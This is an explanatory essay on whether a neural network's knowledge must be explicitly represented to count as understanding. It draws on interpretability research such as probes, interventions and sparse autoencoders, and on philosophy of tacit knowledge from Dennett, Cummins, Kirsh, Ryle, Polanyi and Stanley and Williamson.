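# Must a neural network's representations be explicit to count as understanding?

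## What is the question, and what must one know about neural networks to follow it?

A computer can answer "Paris" to the question "What is the capital of France?" in two different ways. One kind of program looks up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and takes the answer from it. A neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gives the same answer without storing any such sentence. It contains a very large collection of numbers that together determine the answer. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Budding (2025) uses this contrast to ask what, if anything, such a network knows.

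Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what follows from the difference. Some hold that a system that contains nothing like the stored sentence cannot understand its subject, however good its answers are. Others compare the network with a skilled person, who often cannot put the skill into words either. Another worry is whether anybody can understand the network if nobody can find the sentence. These debates all depend on the idea of representation, meaning an internal state that carries information about something and that the system can use as information about it.

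### How numbers can hold a fact

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit is connected to units in the next layer, and each connection has a number called its *weight*. Text is first converted into lists of numbers. Each unit then multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of the connections they came through, adds up the products, applies one more simple operation and passes on the result. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. Its sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and under a common rule that turns negative sums into zero, it passes on 0. These results are the network's *activations*. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change. A fact that the network can produce whenever asked must therefore be in the weights, and it appears in the activations when the network processes a particular input that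 involves it.

Training sets the weights. A language model, which is a network that works on text, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Millions or billions of these steps tune the network until it does the task well, and chatbots then go through further training on sample conversations (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Nobody enters facts such as the capitals of Europe by hand. Engineers decide how the network learns but don't specify what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so researchers have to investigate what it contains.

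*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives a minimal mathematical definition of what it means for weights to hold facts. Suppose we have numbered lists of keys (1. France, 2. USA) and values (1. Washington, D.C., 2. Paris). The facts are a function *f* that maps the position of each key to the position of its value, so *f*(1) = 2 and *f*(2) = 1. A network stores them if it produces the right value for every key, and its capacity is the largest number of facts it can store with a given number of weights.

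That definition leaves open how the network does it, and at least two arrangements would work. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares them. In the more familiar one, the weights act as an associative memory that takes in the numbers for "France" and "capital" and puts out the numbers for "Paris". The number of weights then has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. In the other, the facts are stored in the geometry of the embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that stand for words. The embedding for "France" would be a sum of several lists, one each for its capital, language and currency, and a small later part of the network would select the one needed to answer the question.

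Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer network with *N* subjects and *R* facts about each, embeddings whose length grows only as *R* log *N* are enough. They then trained small networks, froze the part that does the selecting, and supplied embeddings for an entirely new set of facts. The networks gave the right answers with no further training, so the frozen part was a general selector rather than a store of particular facts. It is less clear how far large commercial models work this way, since the main experiments used small networks and synthetic data.

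### Looking inside

The two arrangements look the same from the outside, since both yield "Paris". Interpretability researchers try to look past the output to find out what networks learn and why they behave as they do. The mechanistic branch of the field studies the computations themselves. Going through the units one at a time and noting what each responds to works poorly, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

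Researchers mostly look for *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with a thousand units produces a thousand activations for each input, and these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of units, and the point's distance along it gives the strength of the feature. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

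A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they could run a few hundred sentences about countries through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict each country's continent from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about continents. The network may still not use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A complicated probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe's failure proves little, because the information may be present in a form too complex for that probe to detect.

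An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights that researchers make to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. They can delete something (ablation), copy in activations from a run on a different input (patching) or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). In an example Millière and Buckner give, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is strong evidence that the model used the information, whereas a probe could have shown only that it was present.

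Interventions also have limits. If intervening on a part of the network changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If it does change something, the part matters, but we still don't know what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a cautionary example from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so the immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the silenced region does. In artificial networks, too, later parts can partly compensate for a deleted one.

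A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It approximates the activations *h* by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are feature directions and *z* lists their strengths. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the strengths, so most entries of *z* are at or near zero. Researchers then check which texts activate a feature and name it accordingly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers set the feature's strength to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

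Such a list of features is only one possible description of the activations. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. A named feature is therefore more like a hypothesis, and testing it requires an intervention.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on capital cities. Given a prompt about the capital of China, the model assigned "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find groups of features that became active together, including one group for China and one for the idea of a capital city. When they deleted the China group, the model's leading answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are still capitals, but of other countries.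 When they also amplified the group for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja". Across ten countries, such swaps produced the predicted capital 98 per cent of the time.

So for these simple prompts, the model uses separable parts for the country and the relation, though it still contains no sentence about Beijing. The automatic labels on the features were a poor guide. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain.

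A network can contain information that it makes little use of. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a probe for the truth of statements to a larger Gemma model that was instructed to answer falsely. They split the probe into sparse-autoencoder features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe but not in the model's own output flipped the model's True/False answer in 6 per cent of cases. Deleting features that weighed heavily in both flipped it in 13 to 27 per cent, depending on how many were deleted, and deleting random features flipped it in 1 per cent. This is one probe on one model, but much of what the probe relied on evidently had little influence on the answers.

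### Two claims that sound alike

Someone who insists that a network's representations must be explicit may mean either of two things:

1. A system understands its subject only if it represents it explicitly.
2. People can understand a system only if its representations are explicit.

Claim 1 is about what a system must have inside it to understand France or chess. Claim 2 is about what investigators need in order to explain and predict the system. The meaning of "explicit" tends to shift between the two claims, since the word can mean tokened (present as a distinct item), usable (available to the rest of the system with little further computation), readable (open to an investigator without much interpretation) or reportable (something the system itself can state).

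The claims are easy to confuse. An observer with enough expertise can "read off" the rules of a conventional program from its source code, as Budding puts it, whereas finding a rule in a network takes much interpretive work. This is a difference in how much work the observer must do. Budding also allows that a database closed to every outsider still counts as explicit knowledge for the system that draws on it, so an item can be tokened without being readable. A network might also depend on a concept for which people have no word. Barez and colleagues leave room for this by treating only some of a network's concepts as intelligible to humans.

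"Understanding" also needs a working definition. To understand a subject is to grasp how the things in it relate to each other, and to show that grasp by handling new cases that a memory of old ones would not cover. Beckmann and Queloz find considerable agreement among philosophers of knowledge on the first idea, but the definition is in dispute. Millière and Buckner warn that authors in different disciplines use the word differently and risk misunderstanding each other.

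An invented case shows that neither claim implies the other. Suppose a network forecasts tides but contains no item, in any of the four senses, for the rule linking tides to the moon and the sun. It copes so well with unfamiliar coastlines that we must grant that it understands tides, yet every attempt to explain its forecasts fails because there is nothing in it to read. Claim 1 is then false, and claim 2 may well be true. Now suppose instead that engineers trace how the network arrives at its forecasts, one intervention after another, until they can predict its mistakes. Suppose also that anything without an item for the rule can only compute tides, not understand them. Then claim 2 is false and claim 1 holds.

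Neither claim implies that explicit representation is enough for understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. An investigator could read every entry, yet the machine would understand nothing. Block offered the machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

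The comparison with human skill bears first on claim 1. Speakers of a language routinely form grammatical sentences, though most could not state the rules of its grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that they nonetheless have knowledge that guides their speech. Budding uses the term *tacit knowledge* for information in a network that guides its behaviour through its causal structure without being explicit in the sense under discussion. In its simplest form, the comparison is that since speakers can know their language without being able to state its rules, the lack of a stated rule in the weights of a network that answers correctly should not, by itself, count against the network.

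## When does a system represent something explicitly, and when only tacitly?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that is not explicit, which can mean that it is not tokened, not usable, not readable or not reportable. Speakers can't report the rules of their grammar, but their brains might still contain each rule as a distinct item, which philosophers of mind call a token and a neuroscientist could one day find. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone's belief that whales are mammals is a token of a mental representation with that meaning.

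An invented example shows that a representation can be explicit in some of the four senses but not others. A car's engine controller stores the coolant temperature as a number in its memory, so the temperature is tokened. The fuel pump uses the number directly, and a mechanic with a diagnostic cable can read it, but the car can't report it because it has no temperature gauge. If the manufacturer encrypted the memory and built the key into the pump, the mechanic could no longer read the temperature, though the pump would work as before. If instead the memory stayed unencrypted and someone cut the wire to the pump, the mechanic could still read the temperature, but the rest of the car couldn't use it.

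People can also report things they never stored. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone who knows that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears can say at once that Eeyore has ears, even if they have never considered it. Conversely, the visual system processes a great deal of information that never becomes conscious. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, counts such information as explicitly represented in the brain although the person has no explicit knowledge of it.

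### Dennett's three styles

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew the distinction differently in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983). On his definition, a system represents something *explicitly* if the right place in the system holds a physical object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, that has an interpretation and that some mechanism in the system can read. Chandler (2000) quotes this in *On Being Inexplicit* and notes that philosophers generally want the definition to exclude a neural network's connection weights.

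For Dennett, a system represents something *implicitly* if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly, as the fact about Eeyore's ears does. This definition covers a great deal, since a few axioms imply theorems that nobody has derived. Chandler doubts that such information can explain a system's behaviour unless the system can derive it.

*Tacit* representation is built into the way a system works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator that outputs 4 when given 2 + 2. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but it calculates without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Engineers designed its circuits so that their operation conforms to the rules. Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that looks up its answers in a stored table, whose entries would be explicit.

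Dennett described such a case in an earlier essay. The designer of a chess program complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented many things explicitly, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

A system can conform to a rule without representing it, as the planets conform to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor excluded such cases with the motto "No intentional causation without explicit representation", meaning that a thought can cause behaviour only if its content is explicitly tokened. Spitzer and Chandler appeal to function instead. Engineers designed the calculator to do arithmetic, and natural selection shaped female crickets' bodies to turn towards the song of a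 male of their own species, but the motion of the planets has no function. The philosopher Martin Davies asked whether a single state causes all the behaviour that a rule covers.

The appeal to function works better for the calculator than for the chess program. Chandler proposes that the program has a tacit desire to bring its queen out because its design serves this end. But the designer who made the remark was describing a weakness, which presumably nobody had designed into the program.

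### Executing a rule without representing it

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked where the information about the queen could be if no state of the program ever has that content. It might be in the order in which the program does things, in which case Cummins calls it *control-implicit*. For example, a program that finds faults in electrical circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply works, although no item in its memory has that content.

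A chess program could acquire its habit in the same way. Suppose it considers low-rated pieces first, goes on to higher-rated ones only if it finds no acceptable move, and scores moves by how aggressive they are, which makes sense later in the game. Few opening moves score well, so the search reaches the queen much sooner than the programmer expected.

Information can also be *domain-implicit*, meaning it lies partly in the environment. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist of two lefts, a right and a parked blue station wagon. They lead to the house, but nobody could work out its location from them without the streets or a map. A chess program might have tactics for controlling the centre of the board that good opponents regularly frustrate, until only the queen can protect its knights. The program then brings out its queen, but nothing in it concerns doing so, and Cummins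 says the opponent has that goal, if anyone does.

Cummins denies that a chess program believes it should deploy its queen early, even if the program contains the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen." The program represents the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and reads them when it chooses a move, but it merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. A copy of the instruction may be stored on the computer's disk, but the software that reads this copy is the interpreter that runs the chess program, not the chess program itself.

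The difference between explicit and tacit representation can show in behaviour. When an appliance won't start, an expert checks the plug straight away. A novice remembers that appliances don't start unless they are plugged in, and infers that they should check the plug. The novice is slower and will make different mistakes. Cummins concludes that a system can have the expert's skill without knowing what people with that skill typically know.

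Cummins holds that knowledge and belief require a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence. Executed rules meet neither condition, so he doesn't count them even as tacit knowledge. The dispute is partly about the word "knowledge", since he agrees that such rules carry information and that explanations in cognitive science depend on them. The evidence condition is also harder to apply to a neural network than to a 1980s chess program, because training adjusts the network's weights in response to errors, so evidence does shape what the network executes. But the training algorithm makes the adjustment, and the network doesn't use its weights as premises.

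### The work of getting the information out

Dennett and Cummins both look for an item with the right content. The cognitive scientist Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, instead considers how hard the information is to get. People tend to model explicit representation on printed words, which have a definite place on the page and keep their meaning when we move them. Anyone who knows the language can also grasp their meaning at once, and Kirsh gives this property the most weight.

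His measure of explicitness is how much computation a given creature must do to extract the information. The numeral "5" yields the number five almost immediately. "The fifth root of 3125" stands for the same number, but the reader has to work it out (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3125). "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is also five, but it is even less explicit because it takes more computation to work out.

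Explicitness then becomes a matter of degree, because the amount of computation can range from almost none to more than anyone could perform. It also depends on the user. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can recognise the seventeenth root at a glance. A trend that is obvious in a graph may take minutes to find in a column of figures, because people process visual patterns much faster than numbers.

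According to Chandler, Kirsh counted information as explicit only if the system can get at it in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the size of the expression it has to process. This standard is so strict that a sentence in a logical language, Fodor's model of an explicit representation, may fail it, because the structure of a longer formula takes longer to work out.

Facts stored in a neural network's weights can be explicit in the usable sense but not in the tokened sense. Fodor and his ally Zenon Pylyshyn count none of these facts as explicit, because the same weights hold many facts at once. Andy Clark, a philosopher who followed Kirsh's approach, counts them as explicit if the system can easily retrieve them and use them in various ways.

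Steiner objects that Clark's view confuses what a system is doing with what it could do, because it treats a fact that is stored in the weights but not in use like one that the system is using now. Clark's view also excludes information that a specialised part of the brain holds and acts on but can't pass to other parts. Steiner defines a content as explicit if a distinct structure whose function is to carry it occurs at that moment. These structures may share some parts, but if two contents occupy exactly the same parts at the same time, neither is explicit.

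By that standard, facts that share the same weights are not represented explicitly. Features are a less clear case, because two directions in activation space can involve exactly the same units. Whether such features are explicit depends on whether a direction counts as a distinct structure.

### Usable information in numbers

Kirsh's idea has a mathematical counterpart. Standard information theory measures how much one variable tells us about another by their *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It sets no limit on computation. Intercepted messages in a breakable code therefore have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, even if nobody who intercepts them can read a word. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this with a quantity that depends on who is reading,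 called predictive *V*-information:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *X* is what the reader sees, for example the activations of one layer, and *Y* is what the reader tries to predict. *V* is the set of readers that we allow, such as all linear ones. The term *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for the best of these readers after seeing *X*:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = inf E[ −log₂ *f*(*y* | *x*) ], over all *f* in *V*

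Each *f* is one reader, and *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it assigns to the true answer *y* given *x*. The negative logarithm converts this probability into surprise, measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives 0 bits, ½ gives 1 bit and ¼ gives 2 bits. E is the average over all cases, and inf, the infimum, is the lowest average that the readers in *V* can reach or come arbitrarily close to. ∅ stands for no input, so *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest average surprise without *X*. *V*-information is the amount by which access to *X* reduces it.

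Xu and colleagues require that every reader in *V* can be swapped for one that ignores its input, which guarantees that *V*-information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible reader, *V*-information equals ordinary mutual information.

The exclusive-or function is a good example. Its inputs are two bits, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

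| *a* | *b* | Product *ab* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two bits determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. Now let *V* contain only linear readers. Each reader computes a score *s* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c* can be any numbers, and assigns the answer 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This probability is ½ when *s* is 0, near 1 when *s* is high, and near 0 when *s* is very negative.

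To do well, the reader needs negative scores in the top and bottom rows and positive scores in the middle two. But the top and bottom scores add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, and so do the middle scores, so raising the total for one pair raises it equally for the other. A confident wrong answer also adds more surprise than an equally confident right answer removes, so the reader does best with all three numbers set to zero, which gives a probability of ½ every time. The average surprise is then 1 bit, the same as without seeing *a* and *b*, so the *V*-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

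We next add a unit that computes the product *ab*. An ordinary network unit can do this by adding the two bits, subtracting 1 and turning negative results into zero. The answer equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, so a linear reader can compute it from the three numbers, although the product alone isn't the answer, as the table shows. We can set the reader's score to *k*(*a* + *b* − 2*ab* − ½), which is *k*/2 when the answer is 1 and −*k*/2 when it is 0. With *k* = 2 the average surprise is about 0.45 bits, and with *k* = 10 it is about 0.01. The average approaches zero as *k* grows but never reaches it, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The *V*-information is now 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

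The extra unit added no information that the two bits didn't already contain. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a computed feature "can only make existing information more usable". By a theorem of standard information theory, processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else. *V*-information was deliberately defined so that processing can increase it. For example, deciphering a message makes its content far more usable to someone who can read only plain text, even though the message already contained it.

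*V*-information also depends on which variable is being predicted from which. Some functions are easy to compute and, cryptographers believe, very hard to reverse, so a reader with limited computing power can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to neural networks' internal representations and notes that a representation can have high total information about something but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

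Kirsh's measure and *V*-information complement each other. Kirsh measures how much work it takes to extract given information, while *V*-information measures how much information a reader with given abilities can extract. *V*-information doesn't count the work that readers in *V* are able to do, so how informative the result is depends on the choice of *V*.

### Why a linear reader?

Neuroscientists usually treat information as explicit if a linear decoder can extract it. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain that neuroscientists often call information explicit if it can be extracted in a single, neurally plausible stage of processing. A neuron computes, roughly, a weighted sum of its inputs. So if a linear decoder can extract information from a group of neurons, a neuron that receives their signals could also extract it in one step.

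The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, but a linear decoder can extract little of it. Several stages later, in the inferotemporal cortex of primates, a linear decoder can extract important properties of objects. The intervening stages make this information linearly decodable, as the product unit did for exclusive-or. Processing can also make information harder for a linear decoder to extract. Baker and colleagues cite an image-recognition network trained only to sort objects into categories, in which a linear decoder could recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or the output layer.

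The linear standard is an approximation. It may be too strict, because single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. It may also be too lenient, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, and a linear decoder may combine signals that no real neuron receives together.

The answer also depends on whose abilities we have in mind. A person's retina could count as representing cats for that person's brain, which has the machinery to work out the rest, just as an encrypted file represents its contents for anyone with the key. Baker and colleagues allow the user to be another part of the system, the whole agent or a scientist outside it. If the user is the scientist, readability is usability for an outsider. A network and an investigator have different resources, so a linear probe on a language model may not measure usability for both, as people often assume it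 does. For example, an investigator who trains a probe to find continents has a list of the correct answers, which the network's next layer lacks.

Baker and colleagues separate four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. A rat looking for food in a maze may clearly represent the texture of the walls in a usable format, but that information is useless for the task unless the rat tries to climb out. The retina carries useful information about objects, but not yet in a format that can be used, at least by a linear decoder. A state might also carry useful information in a usable format and still have no effect on behaviour.

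Neuroscientists, too, rely on interventions to show that a system uses a state. For example, they think one area of the visual cortex represents motion partly because interfering with it changes monkeys' decisions about which way a cloud of dots is moving. Researchers often infer one property from another without such a test. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about which notion of representation they had in mind and which they relied on in their publications. Some had actual use in mind but relied on usability in their publications, and nobody did the reverse.

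Baker and colleagues don't think any of these properties amounts to understanding. They find it plausible that a system could have states with all of them and still not understand the world those states represent. If so, a network could represent the world explicitly, in the usable sense, without understanding it.

### When a language model represents anything at all

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state of a system to represent some feature of the world or of its input:

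- **Information:** the state has some mutual information with the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can let its behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits this content.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour with respect to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

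A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink used at the factory that printed it. A driver who uses the map to find the way exploits the information about streets, and could do so from any starting point, while someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk exploits neither kind of information. The driver's behaviour has nothing to do with the ink, so the map represents the streets but not the ink. The conditions for representation don't require the driver to succeed, because a driver who always holds the map upside down will get lost as reliably as another driver arrives.

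Yetman contrasts representation with looking up memorised answers. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 12, so a language model that merely looked things up should fail on sufficiently unfamiliar tasks. In one test that Yetman discusses, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, and the score was 36 per cent. When they paired codes and names at random, it fell to 13 per cent. The scores are modest, though the model had to produce the exact name. The model was unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairs, so its similar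 score on them is evidence that it was not merely looking up names. Yetman's second case is a network trained on the board game Othello.

Yetman infers that these models rely on representations from the lack of any other serious explanation. That inference is too quick if the representations are meant to be of rules. Dennett's calculator represents numbers but not the rules of arithmetic, and it correctly answers sums that nobody has entered before, without a table of answers. So generalisation is evidence against a look-up table, but it doesn't show how much the system does by executing rules it doesn't represent.

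Yetman accepts that behaviour alone can't decide such questions. In his example, Maha has to collect her children from school on the way home from work, by a route she has never driven. If she arrives with the children, she may have followed a map, tried every street or taken every right turn. She might do the last out of habit, without believing that it leads to the school. Her driving would then conform to a rule that she doesn't represent. Cummins likewise distinguished executing a rule from representing it.

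To find out more, researchers have to look inside the network, and Yetman recommends starting with probes. If a small linear probe can extract some information, a much more complex network should be able to use it too. But it may be hard to say what the information is about. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Yetman discusses, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes were 72 to 97 per cent accurate, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements. Those probes had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones. Yetman replies that the activations still carried some information about truth, if only indirectly. That satisfies the information condition, but it doesn't show that the model represents truth.

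None of Yetman's four conditions requires an item that anyone could read or that the system could report. Having explicit items also isn't enough to meet them. A multiplication table lists each answer as a separate, readable entry, but Yetman would still class a network that worked like one as having no representations.

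## What does human skill that cannot be put into words show?

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance. Philosophers and psychologists have explained such cases in at least three ways. The cyclist's knowledge may be hard to put into words, it may be inaccessible to consciousness, or the skill may not consist of stored content at all. How closely a neural network resembles the cyclist depends on which explanation is right.

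### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the assumption that people act intelligently only by first thinking of some truth about what to do. On this view, which he called the intellectualist legend, a chef silently recites the recipe before cooking, and a chess player runs through the relevant rules and maxims before moving. Ryle argued that nobody could then do anything intelligently:

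1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. The chef knows thousands of rules and has to think of a relevant one. A hero about to rescue a drowning swimmer who calls a recipe to mind is being silly.
3. So the chef must consider the recipe intelligently, and on the original assumption this requires first considering another rule, about which rules to consider.
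4. Considering that rule intelligently requires yet another, and so on without end. The chef never starts cooking.

The same difficulty arises when an agent who has the right rule in mind must apply it, since rules are general and situations are particular. A soldier may endorse every strategic principle of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and still be a poor general, because applying them takes good sense. If this good sense came from a further principle, applying that principle would take good sense too.

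Ryle also pointed out that a witty person can't cite the principles behind good jokes, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. But he didn't think success alone makes a performance intelligent, since a well-regulated clock keeps good time without being intelligent. Skilled people also notice their lapses, correct them and build on what worked.

Defenders of intellectualism reply that using knowledge need not be a deliberate act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a driver who brakes at a red light without deciding to consider the proposition that the light is red. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room turn the knob and push because they know that this opens the door, without formulating the thought. If knowledge can guide action automatically, the regress does not arise.

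Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* that automatic mechanisms can't give intellectualists an adequate account of skilful action. Brian Weatherson has revived the regress argument for performances that are intelligent without being deliberate, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. Using the relevant knowledge at the right moment seems to be such a performance, so a mechanism that does this well looks like part of the skill that needs explaining.

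The regress rules out only a system in which explicit rules guide every step. A computer's program is explicitly represented, but the processor needs no further instructions on how to read it, because its circuits carry out each instruction. In Cummins's terms, any system, human or artificial, must execute some rules it doesn't represent. It may still represent other rules explicitly, along with any number of facts about its subject.

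### Hard to state, unconscious or not stored

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists and swimmers may have no idea, or a completely wrong one, of how they stay upright or afloat. In an earlier book, Polanyi had worked out that cyclists steer according to a rule: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the path that restores balance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A cyclist at 20 kilometres an hour therefore needs to turn only a quarter as sharply as one at 10. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would be little help to a beginner.

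Polanyi's explanation is that when people attend to a whole, they rely on its parts without attending to them. We recognise a face at a glance from features we could hardly list. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but even then the picture was only one clue among others. Attending to the parts can also ruin a performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

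This kind of knowledge can be conscious. Polanyi notes that a skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body but can't state the principles that keep a skier upright. Some of this knowledge can eventually be stated. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, although the learner still has to discover how to combine them. Polanyi even equated tacit knowing with understanding, arguing that even a written statement is no use to a reader who doesn't understand it.

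Chomsky used grammar as an example of knowledge that people can't access consciously. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" and never into "Is the man who tall is happy?" They move the "is" of the main clause, not the first "is" in the sentence. Speakers who have never heard of clauses couldn't recognise this rule even if a linguist stated it. On Chomsky's account, a representation of the grammar in a system devoted to language guides their speech, and they can't examine it by introspection, however closely they pay attention while speaking.

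Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, and his brother Stuart denied that experts rely on hidden rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill. A novice driver learns to change gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, a cue that no rule defines. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as saving time, and plans accordingly. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do. An expert eases off the accelerator without deliberating. On this account, drivers who improve stop using the novice's rules, rather than following them unconsciously, and respond to situations from long experience.

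The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own. The adding presumably left him little capacity for deliberate analysis, so the result counts against his having consciously worked through rules. But fast unconscious processing of stored patterns could also explain it, and the demonstration involved only one player.

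The three accounts imply different things about the brain. Suppose neuroscientists found a distinct brain state for the rule about "is" and showed that changing it changed how people form questions. That would support Chomsky and be a counterexample to the Dreyfuses' account, at least for language. It would not contradict Polanyi, who claimed only that people can't put such knowledge into words.

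### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that Ryle was wrong to separate knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. They start from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question of where it is, and "knows who" and "knows when" work the same way. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should be true if Mary knows, of some way of playing, that it is a way for her to play.

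This seems to make skill too easy to acquire. A swimming instructor might point at a swimmer and tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil may correctly believe this and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore added a condition, which *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* illustrates with a cyclist called Hannah. She knows how to ride a bicycle only if she knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride one, and knows it "under a practical mode of presentation".

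Critics find this phrase obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing practical representations to computer programs, which break a task down into steps that the system can already execute. Anyone who represented swimming this way would be able to swim. The evidence from grammar also varies by language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umetj*, that never takes a question or a that-clause.

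Hubert Dreyfus objected that experts handle new situations faster and more flexibly than they could by applying knowledge they already had. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, reply that a skill is a disposition to acquire the right knowledge at the right time. A basketball player who is good at feints comes to know that this defender is likely to fall for one now. Stanley and Williamson count this as knowledge of a fact, even though no general formula could replace it and the player couldn't express it without words like "this" and "now".

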